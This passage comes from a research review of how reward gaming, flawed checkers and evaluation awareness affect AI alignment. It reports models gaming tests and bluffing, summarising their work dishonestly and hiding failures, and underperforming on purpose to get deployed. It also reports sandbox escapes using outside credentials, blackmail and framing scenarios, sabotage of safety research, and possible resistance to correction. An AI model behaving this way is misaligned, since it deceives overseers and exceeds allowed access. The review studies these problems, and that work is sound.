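With f = 0.2 and m = 0.1, J is 0.7. Right answers still earn more than wrong ones, so the model learns the right thing, though in theory at about 70% of normal speed. In one reviewed study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of its training questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Llama 3.1 8B was less tolerant and collapsed when they reversed 30%.

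Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments on simple tasks with deliberately flawed checkers. One checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the model trained against it solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. Another accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A flaw that was rewarded only half the time did no such harm, because the model gained too little from it. A checker's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Even if a flaw is rare at the start of training, the model can come to rely on it after finding it by chance.

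The researchers planted these flaws, but models also find flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi cite a training run, judged by a language model, in which 94% of the trained model's outputs shrank to the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. Gaming the check destroyed the model's capability in this case, so even a developer who cared nothing about safety would want to fix the problem.

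### When a bluff pays better than the truth

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when this kind of training should make a model dishonest. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. If it answers "correct", it supplies nothing, because no test could confirm the claim.

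Let "correct" pay b every time, and let a confirmed bug pay r. A bug report that fails the check pays nothing. If the program really is buggy and the model's evidence passes the check with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average, while the bluff "correct" earns b for certain. Honesty should survive roughly when:

pr/b > 1

With p = 0.77 and b = 1, the ratio is 0.77 when r is 1.0, so bluffing is rewarded more and the model should collapse into it. When r is 1.4, the ratio is about 1.08, and honesty should persist after an early dip.

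Under GRPO, this comparison determines which answers training reinforces. Suppose a group of eight answers contains four bluffs and four honest attempts. With r = 1.0, the expected group average is 0.885, so the bluffs score 0.115 above it and become more likely. With r = 1.4, the honest attempts score 0.039 above the average instead. This advantage is small, but training applies it repeatedly.

Most of the experiments used logic puzzles instead of programs, because a computer can generate unlimited puzzles and check every answer exactly. The model read some facts and rules and decided whether a conclusion followed. Answering "It follows" earned a reward of b even without a valid proof, just as "correct" did for a program. Answering "It doesn't follow" earned r, but only with a complete list of everything that did follow. The table covers a model with 3 billion parameters and a p of 0.77.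 Honesty, the share of false conclusions that the model reported as not following, was 99% before training.

| Ratio pr/b | What honest attempts earned | Runs | Lowest honesty (%) | Final honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | r if the evidence was valid | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | r if the evidence was valid | 4 | 6 to 48 | 68 to 85 |
| 0.95 | r at random, 77% of the time | 4 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
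| 1.07 | r if the evidence was valid | 2 | 84 to 93 | 94 to 96 |

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, including two models judging code and one model that could earn a guaranteed reward by answering "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed.

The early dip comes from the other half of the training data. On a program that really is correct, "correct" is the right answer, and training on such programs makes the model give that answer more often everywhere, including on buggy programs. At the start, honesty therefore rises only if:

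pr/b > 1 + κ

Here κ measures the pull from the correct programs, and p gives more weight to programs the model is still uncertain about. The pull fades once the model is no longer uncertain about the correct programs, and the simpler rule then applies. Before then, it can be strong. For the code models, 1 + κ was about 2.1, and at a ratio of 1.25 one of them went from catching 66% of bugs to catching none. It had recovered only to 39% when training stopped. Even with a ratio just above 1, a run that ends during such a dip can leave a developer with a model that catches fewer bugs than it did at the start.

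### Skill, overpayment and timing

Under the simple rule, the four runs that started at a ratio of 0.95 should have collapsed, but all survived. Training rewarded only valid evidence, so the model got better at producing it, and p rose from 0.77 to about 0.86. This lifted the ratio to 1.06 before honest attempts had died out. In the four control runs, the average reward was the same but was given at random, whether or not the evidence was valid. Training therefore did not favour better evidence, and all four runs collapsed. This is complementarity in an unusual direction, because a gain in skill preserved honesty. It works only near the threshold, since one of two runs survived at 0.93 and none did at 0.80.

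Increasing the reward for honesty can backfire. Before training, the two code models called 80% and 74% of correct programs correct. After training at a ratio of 2, they did so for 79% and 78%. At a ratio of 3, the figures fell to 45% and 52%, although the models caught 93% and 87% of the bugs. The larger reward for finding bugs had led them to report bugs that weren't there. If the models had been scored only on buggy programs, this would have looked like a success.

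The third refinement is to start with a high reward and lower it once the model's skill has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on harder puzzles, where p began at 0.66. They first trained the model with rewards only for answers it could prove, which raised p to 0.77. Then they switched to a lower reward, which would have given the original model a ratio of 0.92 but gave the improved one a ratio of 1.07. In three runs, honesty never fell below 67% and finished between 78% and 82%. When they used the lower reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and finished between 20% and 47%.

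The comparison isn't compute-matched, since the improved model had 200 extra training steps. On these puzzles, a developer could also keep rewarding only proofs. That isn't possible with software tests, because a model that got no reward for answering "correct" would learn to call every program buggy. One code model trained only on buggy programs did this within 30 steps.

A model that has collapsed into bluffing can still tell true from false. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to detect whether a conclusion followed. When they applied it to ten collapsed models, it still ranked a true conclusion above a false one 92 to 99% of the time. Its original cutoff now classed most of the false conclusions as true, so it would need recalibrating before anyone could use it as a lie detector. But the models' internal activity still contained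 the information, much as Shi and colleagues found in fine-tuned models that no longer admitted ignorance.

All these models are small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and training lasted at most 200 steps. Every code result comes from a single run. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread of rewards, but these experiments left out the division. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that including it would move the threshold on their easier puzzles to about r = b, or a ratio of 0.77, but they didn't train a model to check. The exact threshold probably won't carry over to a frontier model. The advice to measure p first, and to compare the reward for a claim with and without evidence, seems more likely to carry over.

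### Gaming that spreads to other behaviour

Learning to game automatic checks can also lead models to misbehave outside the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to game coding tests in the company's own training environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations. For example, they sabotaged safety research and pretended to have values they lacked. When the training instructions described gaming as acceptable, the models still gamed the tests, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear.

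One explanation is that a model has learned from ordinary text that cheats tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so rewarding it for cheating makes it less trustworthy in those ways too. If the instructions permit the behaviour, it no longer counts as cheating, and rewarding it doesn't have this wider effect.

Two groups have since tried to reproduce the result on models anyone can download. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and several ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so nearly every time by the end of training. The researchers then measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two scenarios designed to tempt the model. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the launch of a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could frame a colleague for breaking the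 rules.

Excluding the blackmail test, which critics consider unrealistic, the average misalignment score rose slightly, from 0.265 before training to 0.298 after. With all the tests included, the five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Describing the cheating as permitted brought the scores back to about those of models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented gaming as helpful to developers, then ran the same coding training without permission in the instructions. The model's answers endorsed gaming, even when challenged. Yet after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the model that had not been trained on the documents. A model's answers about a behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to how practising that behaviour will affect it.

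At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got less consistent results from four open models. When the instructions described the flaws and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them anyway in most runs. The wider misbehaviour varied a great deal:

| Model and how it learned of the flaws | Average misalignment (%) | Framed a colleague (%) |
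|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, from instructions | 4.0 to 4.3 | 18 |
| Olmo 32B, from instructions | 6.4 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, from instructions | 4.1 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, from invented documents | 10.0 to 12.8 | 39 to 65 |
| Olmo 32B, from invented documents | 5.7 to 6.3 | 15 to 25 |

These are some of the most misaligned runs, and one test accounts for much of the total. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, hardly changed when its instructions described the flaws. The smallest Olmo model became slightly more misaligned even in a control run with no flaws to exploit, which makes its high scores harder to interpret. Golechha and colleagues also found no clear benefit from permitting the gaming. In their one set of runs on that question, models given permission misbehaved most on the two temptation tests.

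So gaming can spread, but how far depends on the model and the training, and nobody has worked out why. It can also begin before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that a model can learn gaming by imitation when as little as 1% of its example answers contain it. Later reinforcement learning brings out the habit and spreads it to other kinds of task. Many developers train on answers that another model wrote, so one model's bad habits could pass unintentionally to the next.

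### Does fixing the tests serve both goals?

A test that can't be gamed should help with both safety and capability, since the model has to solve the problem and never gets to practise cheating. Jose and Stastny provide evidence for the safety benefit. When they trained the same model on the same problems with the loopholes closed, it didn't become more misaligned. They don't report whether it became better at programming.

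Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect on capability by training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 short programming tasks. One copy trained with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

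Stronger tests made the training reward more accurate but had little effect on the model's capability. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new problems the model trained with the stronger tests led by only 0.20 points, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75. Two other small models gave similar results.

That is surprising, because about half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs, though in the rest the stricter tests were arguably at fault. But the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, and their share of the rewards didn't grow during training, so the model wasn't learning to exploit the tests. The programs were real attempts at the problems that happened to pass. In the experiment with the word "python", by contrast, the model found a trick that worked on every problem and stopped solving any of them. The capability gain from better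 tests therefore depends on whether the model would otherwise have found such a trick. A stronger model, or one trained for longer, is more likely to find one.

Judged by the training scores alone, Zhang's better tests would look like an alignment tax of more than 8 points.

Developers of large models already work to close such loopholes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained to write software, describes coding agents that had passed tests by finding the published fix instead of writing their own. The developers used a separate agent to search for remaining leaks, closed those it found, and repeated this until it found none.

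*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during a single run. Some collections leaked the answer, while others had faults that made honest work impossible, such as a missing problem statement. Fixing the second kind of fault helps capability directly, because a model can't learn much from a task it has no fair way to solve.

On this evidence, fixing tests is one of the better candidates for strict complementarity. It removes an opportunity for models to practise cheating, does not measurably reduce ability in small models, and may prevent a collapse in larger ones. The main drawback is the extra labour, which Jan Leike would call a development tax. Permitting the gaming takes less work, but the model continues to do it, so at best this improves safety without improving the quality of the work.

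Nobody has yet measured in one experiment whether repairing flawed tests makes a model both more capable and safer. A developer could train three copies of a large model with the same amount of computation: one on flawed tests, one on repaired tests, and one on flawed tests with permission to game them. If repair serves both goals, the second copy should solve the most new problems and misbehave no more than the third. The model would have to be able to find the flaws, or the experiment would only repeat Zhang's result at greater expense.

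### Easier-to-monitor reasoning as a by-product

Training a reasoning model hard on automatic checks can also make its written thinking reflect more faithfully what influenced its answers, even though rewards for right answers don't require this. Several researchers noticed that this faithfulness often improves early in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The improvement matters for safety because a second model can check the written thinking for signs of trouble only if that thinking is faithful.

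Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied when this happens. They trained two small models (1.5 and 4 billion parameters) on different kinds of task. Their main test added hints to questions and had another model, the monitor, judge from the written reasoning whether a hint had affected the answer. The score is the share of affected answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of unaffected answers that it clears. For example, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% scores 0.6.

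| Training tasks | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, although this is somewhat exaggerated in the table because the early figure is the best score from any point in the first 300 steps. Varied tasks and instruction following helped most. Adding a final stage of instruction-following training raised the larger model's best score from 0.542 to 0.639, but it also increased the total amount of training.

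Monitorability correlated only weakly with capability, and the correlation was negative in some subjects. Training the smaller model only on instruction following made its reasoning easier to monitor but substantially worsened its performance on other tasks. When Xiong and colleagues let that model write longer responses during mathematics training, its performance improved slightly, but its average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29. Training on hard problems produced a monitorability score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones.

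The gain may also be shallower than it looks. It coincided with less varied answers and more attention to the question, but not with more attention from the answer to the reasoning. A model could therefore mention a hint in its reasoning even if that reasoning had little effect on its answer. A separate test altered the end of the reasoning. Its results mostly matched the monitorability scores in the larger model, which is reassuring, but were mixed in the smaller one.

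Training directly for this by-product is risky, because penalising a model whenever a monitor detects dishonesty can teach it to hide the dishonesty rather than stop. The safer options in these experiments were indirect, such as using more varied tasks and fewer problems that were too hard for the model. Both could conflict with pursuing the highest scores, since developers who want a model to solve very hard problems have good reason to train it on hard problems and let it think for longer.

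## Whether newer and more capable models are better aligned

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that changed one part of a model's training. Commercial models differ from their predecessors in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what caused any change in behavior. But these are the models people use, and if alignment and capability support each other, newer models should show some sign of it. They mostly do behave better on their developers' own tests, though reports from outside testers and demanding users are less consistent.

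### What developers report

Jagadeesh and colleagues gave their test of beneficial traits to models OpenAI had already released. Scores rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5, though the newer models were still relatively weak at staying open to correction and being transparent about their reasoning. Across models, the trait score had a rank correlation of 0.85 with OpenAI's internal test of factual accuracy and 0.84 with DeceptionBench, a test of deception. Its average correlation with all of OpenAI's alignment tests was only 0.25. The higher scores are therefore fair evidence that the newer models deceive less, but they may partly reflect greater knowledge.

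Anthropic's figures have changed more. In one test, the company puts a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and counts how often it uses credentials or files from outside. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

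Two second-hand accounts of Anthropic's system cards describe similar drops. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) covers how honestly models summarise their own coding work. *Section 4a*, part of an unofficial summary, covers cheating at computer tasks by Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not release to the general public.

| Behaviour | Older model | Rate (%) | Newer model | Rate (%) |
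|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5 | 39 | Mythos 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Summarising coding work dishonestly | Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2 | Fable 5 | 4.6 |
| Cheating at computer tasks despite instructions not to | Opus 4.6 | 31.6 | Mythos Preview | 3.8 |

The last two rows compare a flagship model with one from a cheaper range, so they exaggerate what a single generation of progress achieved.

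### Does alignment follow capability?

Some comparisons between Anthropic's models are consistent with safety and capability improving together. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but less well aligned than the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models.

In other comparisons, the more capable model was not better aligned. Digital Applied reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond, a hard coding test, while Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. But Anthropic judged Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards, to be about as well aligned as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 on almost every cybersecurity test but did slightly worse on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. It was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse.

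*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review of that system card, highlights a larger decline. In long conversations about biological weapons, the share of safe responses fell from 94% with Fable 5 to 73% with Fable 5.1 when testers used the model directly. On Anthropic's website, where the model also gets safety instructions, the share fell only from 92% to 89%.

The sandbox figures don't follow capability closely either. Opus 5.5 was worse than Mythos 5.2 at finding known software vulnerabilities (81.3% against 89.6%), but it left the sandbox at almost the same rate, in 3.3% of scenarios. Both models are recent, so the improvement seems to depend more on when Anthropic trained a model than on how capable it is.

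The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to break the rules some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute used another model to detect cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds. It concludes that the rate of cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model. These findings are evidence against both the idea that capability brings alignment and the idea that more capable models inevitably cheat more.

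Even a real improvement in behaviour may not reduce the overall risk. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often but does twenty times as much damage each time, the expected damage doubles. *Overview*, from the same unofficial summary, describes Mythos Preview as Anthropic's best-aligned model at the time and the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low". It cited uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not a worse score.

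### Work that is hard to check

Redwood Research's complaints about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mostly concern large tasks that can't be graded automatically. In one case, a Redwood researcher asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran its tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. When the researcher asked whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

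In other cases too, the model didn't mention a problem until asked, and then admitted it at once. One agent setting up new computers saw error messages showing that the setup had failed, but reported that the job was done. Another, asked to combine several solutions to a problem, didn't point out that the best-scoring one was an obvious cheat.

Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks unfinished than Opus 4.5, but the researcher attributes this mostly to its ability to work with more text at once. It also cheated more, including well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task. The comparison isn't clean, because the researcher began giving models harder work around the time Opus 4.6 came out. But it suggests that a model can become more useful without becoming more candid.

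OpenAI's newer models show a similar split. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that both models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions, so the models could report the obstacles but didn't reliably do so by default.

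Research judgement is even harder to check. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology, such as overestimating how new an idea is. This may be a limit of capability rather than dishonesty, but either way it would mislead a user who can't judge the idea. According to the independent evaluator METR (2026), Mythos 5.2 is nonetheless substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results.

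### Why the trend can't identify the cause

Developers work on capability and alignment at the same time. After training Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic found that about half of its training environments for computer use rewarded some form of cheating or made it possible. Some had rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and the behavior spread to other settings. According to the LessWrong review, Anthropic withdrew the faulty environments from future training and added new ones that discourage cheating. These changes should reduce the use of credentials from outside the sandbox, so they may explain part of the fall to 3.1%. If so, the figure is a success for alignment work and provides little evidence about the effects of capability.

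A fixed test also gets easier as models improve. Redwood Research argues that models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their ability. Suppose a model cheats on 2% of easier tasks and 30% of tasks near its limit. If half of a test's tasks are near its limit, the model cheats on 16% of them overall. A more capable successor with the same two cheating rates might have only a tenth of those tasks near its limit, so it would cheat on 4.8%. But its users would give it harder work and see no improvement.

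Something like this may have happened with Mythos Preview. It rarely cheated at the computer tasks in the table. But on tasks that no model could complete honestly, however capable, it still cheated about 20% of the time, much like earlier models, even after clear instructions not to.

Developers also use test results to decide what to fix, so scores can improve faster than behaviour outside the tests. Anthropic once deliberately trained a version of Opus to cheat, and that model's overall score on the automated audit slightly improved. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* says that Mythos 5 both ran and graded the conversations in the latest audit, so the audit could miss whatever that model tends to miss. Anthropic lists very long tasks, groups of agents and impossible tasks among the audit's blind spots.

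### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the trend even harder to interpret. In its latest audits, Anthropic examined models' internal activity for signs that they were treating a situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, as cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Using a looser measure, the UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

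The sandbox result looks very different depending on which of those two figures applies. Suppose Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly whenever it acts on the belief that it is in a test. If it acts on that belief in 43% of scenarios, its misbehaviour rate in the other 57% would be about 5.4%, still a large improvement on Mythos 5's 39%. If it does so in 96% of scenarios, the rate in the remaining 4% would be about 78%, and the improvement may not be real. Neither percentage comes from the sandbox test itself. The 43% figure is probably the better guide, because considering the possibility of a test is much weaker than acting on it.

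cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. It doesn't always make a model behave better. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes tests of Meta's Muse Spark by the evaluator Apollo, in which the model's reasoning named Apollo and called the scenarios traps for testing alignment. The model took covert actions anyway, and deliberately underperformed so that its developer would still deploy it.

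Models also seem to be most aware of being tested where tests matter most. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Mythos Preview showed this awareness in about 29% of transcripts overall, but more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy. Removing examples of awareness from the training data may not help. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a small training run in which awareness increased even though every such example had been left out.

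### Which kinds of honesty buyers pay for

The adoption argument applies best to honesty that customers can check, so competition should reduce invented facts faster than it reduces overselling. A lawyer can look up a case that a model cites, but may never find out that the model only skimmed the last forty of two hundred contracts. Competition seems to have reduced invented facts on AA-Omniscience.

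Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, made a much more pessimistic version of this argument at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He warned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's report *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

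Redwood Research describes one way this could happen. If developers train a model on real customers' tasks to fix overselling, it could learn to avoid ever being caught taking shortcuts, rather than to stop taking them. On longer tasks, it could also learn to tamper with the records or code that determine its reward, and eventually to resist people who might correct it.

Those who expect commercial pressure to help can reply that AI developers are the most demanding customers. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR that AI is making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. If a model oversells its experiments, Anthropic wastes money and staff time, and has the expertise to notice. A developer that wants AI to do most of its research has to solve much of this problem first. Redwood Research accepts much of this argument, and in April 2026 it gave about a 45% chance that the behaviour it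 had seen would almost disappear within a year.

It is less hopeful about research on AI safety, because developers could fix the problem in ways that don't carry over to it:

| How developers might fix overselling | Likely benefit to safety research that is hard to check |
|---|---|
| Better training data for capability tasks that are fairly easy to check | Little |
| Directing AI research towards goals that are easy to measure | None |
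| Better ways to supervise tasks on which experts mostly agree | Some, but not enough to let AI work unsupervised |
| General methods that make good behaviour carry over to new tasks | Large, unless the models are deliberately hiding their aims |

The reply is convincing for work whose failures show up soon. A bad training method produces a bad model within weeks, but a flawed argument that a system is safe may go unnoticed until the system causes harm. Christiano's conclusion, however, requires models not only to game their scores but to pursue high scores over long periods and against people's resistance, and there is little published evidence of that so far. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, and no long-term strategic deception. Redwood Research likewise doubts that the overselling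 reflects any coherent goal. Monitoring is weaker evidence when models are good at avoiding it, and Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing a hidden task undetected.

### Public data that would separate the explanations

The reported improvement could come from greater capability, from alignment training, or from tests that have become too easy or that models have learned to recognise. Developers already hold much of the data needed to distinguish these explanations. Anthropic, for instance, saves copies of its models during training and makes "helpful-only" versions without safeguards. If capability improves alignment by itself, each new helpful-only version should cheat and oversell less than the last. If only the finished models improve, the improvement comes from alignment training. For this comparison, Anthropic would also have to disclose any honesty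 training that the helpful-only versions had received.

Developers could check whether a test has become too easy for newer models by running old and new models on unchanged tasks, and then on tasks that each model completes about half the time. If the improvement appears only on the unchanged tasks, it would mean that the work had become easier. Developers should also break down rates of misbehaviour by whether the model recognised the test, and report the rate that monitoring finds in ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 rarely leaves its sandbox even when it shows no sign of knowing that it is being tested, the fall from 39% is probably real.

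The question about incentives will take longer to answer. Experts could recheck a sample of finished work some months later and compare their findings with the model's original reports, analyzing easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks separately. If reports become more accurate only on the easy-to-check tasks, buyers are getting little honesty beyond what they can check.

Little of this is public, and developers have been disclosing less. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that almost all leading developers publish capability scores but few publish results on safety and fairness benchmarks. Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Outside groups do examine what companies release. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares how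 far readers can verify the system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But only the developers can run the comparisons on helpful-only versions and saved copies.
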